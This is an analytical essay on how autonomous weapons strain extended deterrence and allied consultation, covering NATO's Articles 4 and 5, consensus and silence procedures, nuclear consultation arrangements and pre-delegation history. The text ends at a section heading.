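# Extended deterrence and alliance consultation when autonomous weapons act faster than ministers can meet

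## What extended deterrence promises, and what autonomous weapons change

Extended deterrence means that one state, the guarantor, discourages an attack on another, the protected ally, by promising to respond on the ally's behalf, if need be with nuclear weapons. The United States makes this promise to the other members of NATO and, under separate treaties, to Japan and South Korea. Over decades, guarantor and allies have built procedures for consultation, meaning talks among allied governments before, during or after a decision to use force. Those procedures depend on having time to talk. An autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it, can act before the governments have time to consult.

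With existing technology, a NATO member on the Russian border could set a gun battery to fire by itself at any low-flying aircraft that crosses the border and matches a stored profile. Suppose that one night the radar picks up an aircraft, the software classes it as an attack drone, and the guns shoot it down seconds later, while the duty officer is still reading the alert. The wreckage contains the bodies of two Russian airmen. Officials in Washington learn of it forty minutes later from the ally's defence ministry. They neither chose to shoot nor were consulted, but their government has promised to help defend the ally if Russia retaliates.

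No allied autonomous weapon appears to have done this yet, but crewed aircraft have come close. In June 2026 a French fighter on a NATO mission shot down a drone in Latvian airspace (Sytas and Laizans, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*, 2026). NATO forces brought down another over Lithuania in September (Euronews, *NATO 'committed and ready' after shooting down drone over Lithuania*, 2026), and in November jets tried twice to hit one there and failed (Euronews, *'A restless and difficult night' in the Baltics*, 2026). Allies already fire at real intruders, and the hypothetical case differs only in that the weapon has no pilot.

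### What the promise has to do

A state can deter an attack by making it likely to fail (deterrence by denial) or by threatening to inflict harm afterwards that outweighs the attacker's gains (deterrence by punishment). Air defences around Seoul work by denial. A submarine with nuclear missiles works by punishment, because it can devastate a country that seizes a border village even though it cannot hold the village itself.

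The distinction between denial and punishment matters here because only denial usually requires an immediate response. An interceptor that arrives a minute late fails, while a reprisal can still hurt the attacker a week later. The pressure to let machines fire by themselves therefore comes mainly from the need to stop drones and missiles in flight, but allies developed their most elaborate consultation procedures for punishment, especially nuclear punishment.

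A promise to defend another country is harder to believe than a promise to defend one's own. A government whose own territory is under attack has little choice about fighting, and few adversaries would expect it to do nothing. A guarantor can stay out, which may keep its own cities safe, while joining a war against a nuclear-armed attacker may get them destroyed. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. Adversaries and allies can both see why a guarantor might stay out, so guarantors station troops abroad, sign treaties and plan jointly with their allies largely to reduce doubt that they would fight.

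Credibility is how strongly an adversary and an ally believe that the guarantor would respond. The promise also depends on restraint, which gets less attention. Restraint is the assurance that the alliance will not use force without cause or beyond what its governments intend. A threat deters only if the adversary can avoid attack by holding back. If it expects to be attacked anyway, it gains nothing by holding back and may strike first.

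*Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), an essay by the independent researcher Burak Oktenli in Global Security Review, states that "credibility in the machine age includes the credibility of restraint." This requirement predates autonomous weapons, because a threat to respond to an attack implies a promise to hold fire if there is none. Autonomy makes it harder for the same weapon to meet both requirements. The border battery is very likely to respond to an intruder because it can fire without waiting for an official who might hesitate. For the same reason, it is less likely to hold fire when the intruder is a lost airliner.

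The research organisation RAND observed in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that deterrence had until then involved humans trying to dissuade other humans. It judged that machines would probably be worse at understanding the signals involved, especially signals meant to calm things down. The study was exploratory, drew on a wargame and is six years old, but the worry is still reasonable for the battery, which cannot recognise that a pilot is turning back because he has realised his mistake unless someone has programmed it to.

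### Abandonment and entrapment

The protected ally fears abandonment, in which the guarantor fails to provide the help it promised. The guarantor fears entrapment, in which the ally draws it into a conflict it did not choose. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. An unconditional guarantee reassures the ally but may tempt it to take risks, while a guarantee with many conditions protects the guarantor but leaves the ally unsure whether help will come.

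The ally may have put the battery on automatic partly out of fear of abandonment, because help from across an ocean will not arrive within the first minute and might not arrive at all. Officials in Washington, meanwhile, see that foreign software could trigger their commitment to defend the ally. Global Security Review calls this "entrapment at machine speed": the guarantor inherits an escalation decision that it did not make, and that was made too fast for the consultation the allies had promised each other. Machine speed here means that detection, choice and firing finish before a person can meaningfully review them. The essay's argument is theoretical, and it includes no case of this happening. How often allies have drawn guarantors into wars by older means is also disputed.

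Smaller allies have reason to worry about the guarantor's machines too. Valášek (2017), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Disrupt Alliances*, pointed out that countries fighting together want a say in how the group fights, and that they lose it if drone swarms choose their own tactics and targets. Governments would take the blame for civilian deaths from strikes they did not control. He granted that capitals already delegate decisions to commanders and carry the political risk when an operation goes wrong, but argued that they can then find and punish the guilty person, which they cannot do with AI.

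Commanders remain legally responsible for the autonomous weapons they use, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes. But the article also acknowledges that a weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator log or video, leaving an inquiry with less evidence. An ally trying to reassure its guarantor after a mistaken strike would have the same problem.

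### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

How much a weapon shortens the time governments have to decide depends partly on what its operator still has to do. There is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the Pentagon's categories, like the everyday shorthand, are based mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets.

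With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, meaning each use of a weapon against one target or group of targets. Many of the drones now flying in Ukraine work this way. A remote pilot picks the target and software steers the "last mile" (Kramer, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026). Jamming is less effective against these drones because they can finish the run without a radio link. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) lists the Hornet, Darts and RAM-2X among the models with this kind of terminal guidance. Ukraine sends them against supply lines more than 100 km behind the front.

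With a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless a person stops it. The long-serving Phalanx gun, which US and Japanese warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles, works this way. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires while the crew watch and can order it to cease. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* makes a serious case for such systems. In a mass drone attack, it argues, waiting for a person to approve every intercept can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. US policy allows supervised weapons for time-critical defence like this. The border battery was also a supervised weapon, but its duty officer had only about three seconds to stop it, which made the formal supervision almost worthless that night.

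Nobody can approve or call back a shot from a weapon that operates with humans out of the loop. Russia's V2U drone is probably one such weapon. Ukrainian technicians who took apart intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need, but enough onboard computing to run AI software, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In combat the drones appeared to select targets independently and coordinate using visual markings. CSIS's hedge, "likely fielded", seems right because the evidence comes from wreckage and observed behaviour.

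These categories depend at least as much on how a weapon is set up as on the weapon itself. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade flies Bumblebee, a drone that works with or without a pilot and is made by Swift Beat, the company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt. A guarantor may therefore know exactly which systems its ally owns but not which setting they are on at a given time.

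The terms are also used loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely treat "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" as interchangeable. The American definitions, set out in the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), are themselves under revision. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Gallego (2026), a U.S. senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could put American troops, allies and partners at risk. He asked how the secretary would address that risk if the revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement.

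### What the weapons were doing by late 2026

The clearest case is a Russian drone attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. A small Molniya drone flew at a petrol station, hit a wall on the way in and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Its operators had programmed it to fly to that station. Investigators believe that once there, it was meant to choose its own aiming point, most likely propane tanks, from the objects it had been trained to recognise.

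The evidence that no pilot was involved is fairly good. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, that the group of about six emitted no radio signals, and that each of the recovered drones officials showed to reporters held an Nvidia minicomputer worth a few hundred dollars. Kramer writes that Nvidia confirmed the make from photographs, but those photographs showed two other drones. Readers have only the word of Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war, for what the targeting code contained.

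Experts believe the three Ukrainians killed by the drone were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. People still chose the city and the petrol station, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) observes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators selected only a category of target, not the individual victims.

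Ukraine may have used autonomous drones to kill soldiers earlier, around mid-2024. According to a report that surfaced in June 2026, Ukrainian forces near Chasiv Yar released ten drones that cut their own communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human input in the final decision. The claim comes from a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially says it fields no such weapons. That position has become harder to defend because, according to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, with no known deaths so far.

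Autonomous weapons still play a small part in the war in Ukraine. The head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre told The Strategist that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use on the front line by August 2026. One of them scans battlefield video to show a person where to look. It finds roughly 70 percent of enemy hardware and takes about 2.2 seconds per target. An earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that such systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves, and The Cipher Brief likewise calls full autonomy rare. The events of 2026 weaken the CSIS finding but do not overturn it.

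Ukraine has no NATO-style American guarantee, so its war provides evidence of what autonomous weapons can do but hardly any of how an alliance copes with them. The evidence from allies comes mostly from exercises. Global Security Review reports that in February 2026 more than 200 Australian, British and American personnel tested about thirty autonomous capabilities off Australia's east coast, including a live strike by a one-way attack munition. It also reports that the three navies had shown in earlier rounds that they could control one another's autonomous craft.

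### Three decisions that people run together

Suppose the ally's battery has fired and killed the two airmen. A person or a machine decided within seconds to fire at one target, under rules the ally's government had approved long before. Ministers could not have met in that time. The same would be true if a frightened conscript had fired a machine gun, so autonomous weapons did not create this problem, but they do make it arise in more places and more often.

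Widening the conflict is a separate decision. The ally might strike the airfield the aircraft came from, Russian artillery might shell the battery, or the United States might send fighters. People normally make these choices, and they have hours or days in which to call each other first.

Using nuclear weapons is another separate case. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the allies' most formal consultation arrangements, such as the guidelines the United States and Japan issued in December 2024, exist for decisions that serious.

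Escalation from a first shot to general war takes several steps, though much writing about machine speed treats them as a single decision. Small Wars Journal warns of a battlefield "flash crash", like the sudden market collapses that trading software can cause, but says this requires the other side to have automated its defences too. If a Russian battery automatically returns fire and an allied launcher automatically responds, the conflict widens one engagement at a time without anyone deciding to widen it. If the Russian commander has to call Moscow first, the automatic exchange stops and diplomats again have hours to act. Nuclear use would still depend on people, though they might be frightened and unsure what their own machines had just done.

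Guidelines for bringing ministers together over a nuclear decision don't address an autonomous gun that fires before ministers can meet, so the nuclear procedures are no reason for comfort.

Once some of their weapons act at machine speed, which of these decisions (to fire at one target, to widen a conflict, to use nuclear weapons) can allied governments still consult on, and what happens to the guarantee where they can't? Allies already cannot consult on a single shot as it happens, so any say they have must come earlier, when the rules are written. It is least clear whether they can still consult on widening a conflict.

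## How allies consult before using force, and how long it takes

After its battery killed the two Russian airmen, the ally's government would probably telephone Washington first and its ambassador to NATO in Brussels soon afterwards. Every member keeps an ambassador at NATO's headquarters there, and together the ambassadors form the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body. Ministers or heads of government sometimes take their place, but the Council's decisions have the same force either way. Because the ambassadors live in Brussels, the Council can meet within hours.

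### What Articles 4 and 5 promise

Under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the allies consult whenever one of them believes that the territory, political independence or security of any of them is threatened. The ally that asks for consultation does not have to prove the threat first. Bob Deen, an analyst at the Dutch think tank Clingendael, told Global News that the article lets every ally urgently put a threat on the North Atlantic Council's agenda.

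Consulting under Article 4 does not commit allies to act. A NATO official told Airforce Technology that the consultations "do not prejudge any further action by the Alliance", though a request can itself send a signal to an adversary. Allies first invoked the article in 2003 and had done so nine times by late September 2025, according to NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4*. Five of those requests came from Turkey.

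"Consultation" is also a broad term. It can mean as little as exchanging information, but it can also mean that a government tells its allies what it has done or is about to do, or that all of them try to agree on a common policy. Only in the last case can the other allies shape a decision before someone takes it. In July 2015, after a series of terrorist attacks, Turkey went to the Council partly to inform the allies of measures it was already taking, and that was a proper Article 4 consultation. By the same standard, an ally would be consulting if it told the Council the next morning that its battery had killed the two airmen by mistake.

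NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* calls collective defence the alliance's most fundamental principle. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them, and each ally must assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Each government decides for itself what is necessary, so one may send an armoured division and another a field hospital. American negotiators insisted on this freedom in 1949 because the Senate would not have accepted a treaty that put the country at war automatically.

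The allies promised to act "forthwith", but they set no deadline and did not make a Council decision a condition of fighting back. Under the United Nations Charter, a country under attack may defend itself at once, and its allies may join in without waiting for the Council. The border battery therefore legally needs permission only from its own government. NATO has never required an ally to consult before firing its first shot in self-defence, though people who worry that machines will act too fast for its consultation procedures sometimes write as if it had.

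### Consensus and silence

The Council decides by consensus, without a vote. A text passes when no ally objects to it, even if some allies dislike it. The Secretary General, who chairs the meetings, sounds out the delegations beforehand and looks for wording they can all accept.

When a draft is nearly settled, the Secretary General can put it under the silence procedure. Every delegation receives the text with a deadline of hours or days. If nobody objects in writing by then, the allies have adopted it. An ally that objects "breaks silence", and the draft goes back for negotiation. The procedure saves a meeting, and a reluctant government can let a text pass without speaking in its favour.

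The silence procedure does not overcome real opposition. In early February 2003, with the American invasion of Iraq approaching, Secretary General George Robertson used it for a proposal to begin planning the defence of Turkey. France and Belgium, with German support, broke silence on February 10, and Turkey invoked Article 4 the same day. The allies resolved the dispute six days later by moving the decision to a defence committee on which France did not sit. The defensive deployment that followed lasted from the end of February to early May. The delay came from disagreement over contingency plans for an ally that nobody had yet attacked.

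### What the clock shows

The first hijacked aircraft struck New York at 8:46 a.m. on September 11, 2001, mid-afternoon in Brussels. The North Atlantic Council met that evening and issued a statement of solidarity. The next evening, a little over a day after the attack, the allies declared that Article 5 would apply if the attack was found to have come from abroad. American officials then briefed the Council on the evidence against al-Qaeda, and on October 2, three weeks after the attack, NATO Secretary General George Robertson confirmed that the condition was met. The United States and Britain began bombing Afghanistan on October 7.

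After the September 11 attacks, the allies began consulting weeks before the military response. They discussed whether the treaty applied and what support to give, while Washington kept control of the campaign. The one decision that could not wait on the day itself was whether to shoot down hijacked airliners. The US government made that decision without consulting the Council, and was still too late. According to the 9/11 Commission, the American vice-president passed on permission to fire between 10:10 and 10:15 that morning, after the last of the four planes had crashed at 10:03.

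When drones entered Poland on the night of September 9–10, 2025, allies used force first and consulted afterward. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, told parliament that the first drone crossed the border at about 11:30 p.m. and the last at about 6:30 the next morning. Polish and Dutch aircraft opened fire during the night. RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, credits two Dutch F-35 fighters with shooting down several of the drones, probably with radar-guided missiles. Poland asked for Article 4 talks only after that, according to To Vima's *What NATO's Article 4 Means as Poland Calls for Talks*. The Council took up the request on September 10, roughly half a day after the first drone had crossed, helped by the fact that the ambassadors already had their weekly meeting that day.

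Dutch pilots could fire over Poland because their government had agreed beforehand to let them. The allies had consulted about such situations months or years before that night, but only in general terms.

The Council has often taken longer than it did over Poland:

| What happened | When the Council met | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the United States, September 11, 2001 | The same evening | Article 5 confirmed on October 2, after 21 days |
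| Syria shot down a Turkish jet, June 22, 2012 | June 26, after 4 days | Condemnation of Syria |
| Russian drones entered Poland, September 9–10, 2025 | September 10 | More air patrols in the east, announced on September 12 |
| Three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace, September 19, 2025 | September 23, after 4 days | A warning to Russia |
| Three Russian missiles hit Poland, November 20, 2026 | November 23, after 3 days | No agreement on earlier interception by December 2 |

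Diplomats can meet faster than this when they feel they must, so the intervals depend on how urgent they thought the matter was as well as how fast they could meet. In the case of the Turkish jet, NATO's *North Atlantic Council to meet following Turkey's request for Article 4 consultations* (2012) announced on a Sunday that the ambassadors would meet on the Tuesday. The fighters over Estonia had left after about twelve minutes, so no Council decision that afternoon would have changed what they did.

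In another, clearer Turkish case, the ambassadors consulted too late to influence the first exchange of fire, but they decided what kind of help Turkey received afterwards. On October 3, 2012, Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians. Turkish artillery fired back the same day, and Turkey asked for consultations. Seven weeks later it requested Patriot air defence missiles. The allies agreed to send them, hoping that a defensive system would calm the border.

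### Twelve days without an answer

The most recent test of allied consultation came in November 2026, when missiles fell in Poland, and the allies were still arguing about them in early December. On the day, officials spoke of two missiles and a suspected drone, and NATO condemned the incident at once (PBS News, *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace*, 2026). By the morning of the Council meeting on November 23, Polish prosecutors had identified all three objects as cruise missiles (Newpost, *NATO*, 2026). Investigators who had the wreckage took two or three days to identify objects that an automatic battery would have had to classify in flight.

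Warsaw at first wanted to invoke Article 4 but settled for an extraordinary Council meeting without it, according to Kommersant's *Польша не задействовала статью 4 Устава НАТО после прилета ракет и дрона* (2026). The choice affects the signal more than the procedure, because the same ambassadors meet either way. One possible reason is that the Secretary General's office had apparently urged allies to hold back from invoking Article 4 because it would lose its meaning if invoked often, according to Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026), which relays a report by the news outlet of that name.

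That account comes second-hand from anonymous sources, but it fits what other allies were doing. In September 2026 Germany took a failed drone attack on Leipzig airport to the Council, also without invoking Article 4 (dpa-AFX, *Nato berät über Drohnen-Angriff*, 2026). In August the ambassadors had discussed violations of Polish and Romanian airspace and a run of drone incidents, according to NATO (2026). The official tally of Article 4 requests is therefore a poor measure of how often the allies now consult after an incursion.

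Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, had argued that shooting down a missile over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request and before it reached Poland, would count as self-defence. On December 1, Secretary General Mark Rutte said there was no consensus among the allies for this. ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) reports that General Alexus Grynkewich, the American officer who commands NATO's operations as SACEUR, had meanwhile sent a surveillance plane and was considering what else to deploy.

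Foreign ministers met the next day, twelve days after the missiles fell. Several backed the Polish request, and Canada's minister promised to take it very seriously. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said he was alarmed that the war might spread in ways he called "almost unimaginable". The Associated Press's *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles and drones* (2026) judged new collective action unlikely.

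These ministers were under no time pressure, yet they disagreed about where an ally may open fire on a missile heading its way. Governments must settle such a rule in advance if a machine is to apply it, and they evidently find that hard even when they have time. Sikorski had raised a broader version of the problem in October, when he told the Financial Times that the allies had no agreed definition of the point at which Russia had gone too far, as Izvestia Ukraine reported.

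### How NATO would consult on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, and the host governments wanted to know whether anyone would ask them before using one. At a meeting in Athens in May 1962, the United States and Britain promised to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, time and circumstances permitting.

The Athens guidelines, which NATO has since declassified, spelled out what that condition meant. The commitment to consult was firmer for less severe attacks. If the Soviet Union made an unmistakable nuclear attack, allied forces would reply with nuclear weapons, and ministers expected hardly any chance to consult. If it launched a full-scale conventional invasion, they thought there would be time. If it made a smaller attack that conventional forces could not contain, the Council had to discuss the matter before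 anyone used a nuclear weapon.

The right to be consulted in a crisis is of little use to a defence minister who doesn't know the plans. In December 1966 the NATO allies created the Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers discuss nuclear policy and planning under the Secretary General's chairmanship. Every member except France takes part, including those with no nuclear weapons on their soil. The group is useful mainly in peacetime, when ministers learn what the weapons are for, help write the political guidelines for their use and review the exercises.

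A NATO nuclear mission, which could involve European pilots dropping American bombs, needs explicit political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and British prime minister. NATO has published these requirements, but it keeps the detailed steps and the time it expects them to take secret.

Because the group works by consensus, a single ally could in principle withhold approval for a NATO mission. But it could not stop an American president from ordering a missile launch from an American submarine, because those submarines also answer to a purely national chain of command. The British prime minister likewise keeps the final say over Britain's submarines.

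### The arrangements in Seoul, Tokyo and Northwood

Like NATO's treaty, the American treaties with South Korea and Japan leave each party free to decide how to respond to a common danger. The parties consult when one of them feels threatened, and each has promised to act according to its own constitutional processes. Neither treaty created a standing council like NATO's, so governments in Asia had to set up their nuclear consultations separately and much later.

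South Korea got its forum in April 2023, when presidents Joe Biden and Yoon Suk Yeol issued the Washington Declaration. It created the Nuclear Consultative Group, in which senior officials of the two countries, mainly from the defence ministries, discuss nuclear planning. The United States also promised to "make every effort to consult" Seoul on any possible use of nuclear weapons on the Korean Peninsula, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons. Like the Athens condition about time, the phrase "every effort" leaves the United States room to act without consulting first.

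In July 2024 the American and South Korean presidents endorsed guidelines for nuclear deterrence and operations on the Korean peninsula. The text is classified, but public statements show that the governments have worked on consultation in a crisis, on sharing sensitive information, and on how South Korea's conventional forces would support an American nuclear operation. They have not disclosed who would call whom, how long the call might last or what would happen if the line failed.

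Japan and the United States have held a regular dialogue on extended deterrence since 2010. In December 2024 they announced their first guidelines for it but did not publish them. The official summary mentions stronger procedures for consultation and communication, and more careful public messaging. The Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper, cited unnamed government sources as saying that Tokyo could use an existing alliance channel to tell Washington its views on nuclear use. Washington would not be committed to following Tokyo's advice.

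Global Security Review assumes that the guidelines also depend on people having time to meet. That is a reasonable guess about a document written for nuclear crises, but outsiders cannot check whether it includes a faster procedure or mentions conventional autonomous weapons.

Japan has an older and more specific right to be consulted. Under notes exchanged in 1960, the United States must consult Tokyo before using its bases in Japan for combat operations that are not in Japan's own defence. Japanese governments have said that Washington has never formally requested such consultation. This makes the duty hard to assess, because the occasion may never have arisen or both governments may have preferred to talk more discreetly.

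In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, France and Britain stated that their nuclear forces remain independent but can be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. They did not define "extreme threat" or "response". A joint steering group, led from the French president's office and the British Cabinet Office, now coordinates policy, capabilities and operations. The group matters partly because France has no seat in the Nuclear Planning Group. However, it does not include countries that the declaration might help to protect, such as Poland and Estonia.

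### Does faster warfare break the bargain?

Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave the fullest early account of how military AI might strain alliance consultation. He argued that allies decide by bargaining because they have different interests, forces and appetites for risk. They need time to compromise, and more of it when some fear abandonment and others fear being dragged into a war. AI leaves them less time, because an adversary that uses it can move and strike faster, and because the allies' own systems will find targets that they can hit only briefly.

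In one of his examples, an AI system spots a rival preparing to move mobile missile launchers out of their garrison. Governments that disagree about whether to strike, or to do anything, have to settle it before the launchers disperse and become far harder to find. Commanders lower down would face the same problem with ordinary targets. A government acting alone would also be in a hurry, but it would not have to persuade anyone else.

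He also gave reasons why the talks might take longer even as the time available for them shrinks. Some allies may trust AI warnings less than others do, so ministers might spend their few hours arguing about whether to believe one. In a 2018 survey that he cites, 13 percent of people in Japan and 17 percent in South Korea said they trusted AI, against 25 percent in the United States and 43 percent in Turkey. Such a delay is plausible, but the survey is weak support for it, since it is eight years old and asked the public about AI in general. Defence ministers may think differently about a particular radar. An adversary could also circulate a faked video of an allied leader doubting the alliance, which the other allies would have to check before continuing the talks.

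The launcher example is less convincing than it looks, because without the AI system the allies would have learned of the launchers later, or never, and would have had even less time to talk. Better sensors lengthen the warning and faster weapons shorten it, and nobody can say in general which effect will be larger. But detecting the launchers certainly gives the allies a decision they would not otherwise have faced. If they fail to agree, they show their own members, and perhaps their adversary, that the alliance is divided.

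Allies never promised one another that they would always consult before acting. When NATO's Council adopted a resolution in 1954 urging members to consult more, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, accepted it only within the bounds of common sense. He told the others that in a sudden emergency it was more important to act than to discuss. NATO notes that members could still voice the same reservation today. The 1962 Athens guidelines made this reservation part of nuclear policy, and the Korean arrangement includes it through the phrase "every effort".

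Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* gives some of the best figures on how long NATO would have had to consult. Until 1978, analysts thought that the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an invasion of Western Europe, which would leave NATO's leaders about a week to choose a response. After the Soviet side modernised its forces, the estimates fell to 14 days of preparation and four days of deliberation. Later, when NATO planned its defence against ballistic missiles, it had to accept that an interception would leave no time for political consultation. The paper is a work of theory and offers a framework for others to test.

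The alliance's promise to consult has always had an exception for lack of time, and that exception easily covers a machine that fires in a split second. Global Security Review therefore overstates the promise when it warns that an ally's machine could prevent the promised consultation.

Allies now need that exception more often. The Athens ministers had a Soviet nuclear strike in mind, and missile defence was also meant for war. The 2026 shootdowns over Latvia and Lithuania happened in peacetime. RUSI adds that Romanian fighters shot down at least three drones in July and that a Spanish jet shot down another over Romania in August. In each case a pilot was there to look, hesitate and ask a controller on the ground. If automatic guns take over part of that work, which is tempting when drones are cheap and air-to-air missiles are scarce, there will often be no pilot to make those checks.

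This also changes what governments must consult about beforehand. Ministers who agree on orders for pilots can leave much to the pilots' judgement and training. With an automatic battery, they have to decide, or let an engineer decide, how closely a radar track must match a stored profile before the gun fires. The change is one of degree, because warships and air defence batteries have had automatic modes for decades, but few foreign ministries have much experience negotiating software settings with 31 other governments.

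So far, speed has mattered less in decisions about widening a conflict than Lin-Greenberg's argument would suggest. The Council took four days to hold its first formal meeting about three fighters over Estonia. Planners in 1978 expected it to have the same amount of time to decide how to respond to an invasion. In November 2026, the allies had not reached an agreement after twelve days. Lin-Greenberg could fairly reply that this proves his point, since allies who can't agree in twelve days are very unlikely to agree in an hour. But it also means that giving them more time would not be enough.

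An automatic exchange of fire could still use up the remaining time before the ambassadors reached the meeting. No allied government has yet had to consult under those conditions. When NATO's time to deliberate shrank in the late 1970s, it improved its communications, held more alert exercises, and gave its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures before the politicians had met.

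## Why allies authorise force in advance

A propeller drone of the kind Russia launches at Ukrainian cities flies at about 180 km/h, or 3 km a minute. If it crosses an ally's border on its way to a town 50 km inside, it reaches the town in about 17 minutes. A jet drone flying at 600 km/h takes 5 minutes. A short-range ballistic missile launched at 45 degrees takes roughly four minutes to hit a target 300 km away. This estimate ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, and uses the formula √(2R/g) for the flight time, where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s².

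Defenders can't spend all of this time deciding whether to fire. A radar has to detect and track the object, someone has to identify it, and an interceptor has to reach it. Suppose the radar needs one minute, identification three and the interceptor one. For a ballistic missile, identification might take only one minute, because its speed and arc make it easier to recognise.

| Threat | Flight time | Detection, identification and interception | Left for a decision |
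|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone, 50 km away | 17 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Jet drone, 50 km away | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | None |
| Ballistic missile, fired from 300 km away | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 minute |

The allowances are guesses, and the result for the jet drone depends heavily on how fast someone can identify it. The allies would do worse if they relied on NATO's alert fighters, which normally have up to 15 minutes to take off. By then the slow drone has flown 45 of its 50 km. To stop it, the allies need aircraft that are already in the air, or guns and missiles close to the town.

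Many towns are also less than 50 km from the border. On May 29, 2026, a Russian Geran-2 drone struck an apartment block in the Romanian city of Galați and injured two people. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that the drone had spent about four minutes in Romanian airspace, long enough to fly 12 km at 180 km/h. With the allowances above, the defenders would have needed five minutes to hit it, even without pausing to ask permission.

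The North Atlantic Council needs hours to meet. To give the ambassadors two hours, a radar would have to detect the slow drone 360 km away and the jet drone 1,200 km away, and officers would have to know where each was heading. A drone bound for western Ukraine can look like one bound for Poland until it turns. Most ambassadors would have to ask their capitals for instructions even if they were on a permanent video call, so the call wouldn't solve the problem.

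Governments therefore have to consult on rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against what a force may fire, before the occasion arises. They also have to give someone authority in advance to apply those rules, which is called pre-delegation.

The short time available is a much better argument for taking ministers out of the decision than for taking people out altogether. Twelve minutes is plenty for an officer who already has permission to use force, and probably enough for that officer to telephone a minister on duty. The number of incoming weapons puts more pressure on the officer than their speed does. If twenty slow drones arrive together, one officer with twelve minutes has 36 seconds for each.

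### The nuclear precedent

In April 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised American air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft without asking him first, because Soviet bombers might have reached American cities before anyone could contact him. He signed a wider authorisation in May 1957, and by the end of 1959 selected senior commanders held detailed instructions for using nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they had no time or means to get his decision. The US government kept these documents secret for about four decades.

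John F. Kennedy inherited Eisenhower's advance authorisation for commanders to use nuclear weapons. In January 1961 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander facing a large Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if the telephone failed. Kennedy still left the arrangement in place. Without it, an enemy might have been able to prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting a few cables.

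A review in October 1968 found a defect in the instructions for nuclear retaliation. If an attack left the president dead or missing, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack had been conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country had made it. Commanders could have caused a catastrophe by following these instructions, without anyone misreading a radar. Lyndon Johnson approved changes that narrowed the response.

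Alongside written authority, the United States and its allies built physical controls. Britain hosted sixty American Thor missiles between 1959 and 1963 under a dual-key system. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither government could fire alone. Arrangements elsewhere were looser. In late 1960, visiting members of Congress found West German fighter-bombers on alert with American nuclear bombs under their wings, guarded by a single young American sentry.

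In June 1962, Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the nuclear weapons in Europe. These are locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. An officer who had a weapon, and even an order to use it, could no longer set it off without the code.

Each lock increased control but somewhat reduced readiness, since the weapon could not be used if the code never arrived. Forces that prized readiness resented this. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, later wrote that the Air Force had set the unlocking codes to eight zeros so that nothing would slow a launch, which the Air Force denied.

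Pre-delegation of nuclear authority in the 1950s was a last resort in case the president was dead or could not be reached. When a drone crosses into Estonia, ministers can be reached, but they cannot decide before the drone has to be engaged. The authority to fire therefore has to work routinely, in peacetime and over inhabited towns. It covers far smaller weapons than the 1950s authority did, but there are far more occasions to use them.

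### Who could fire before 2026

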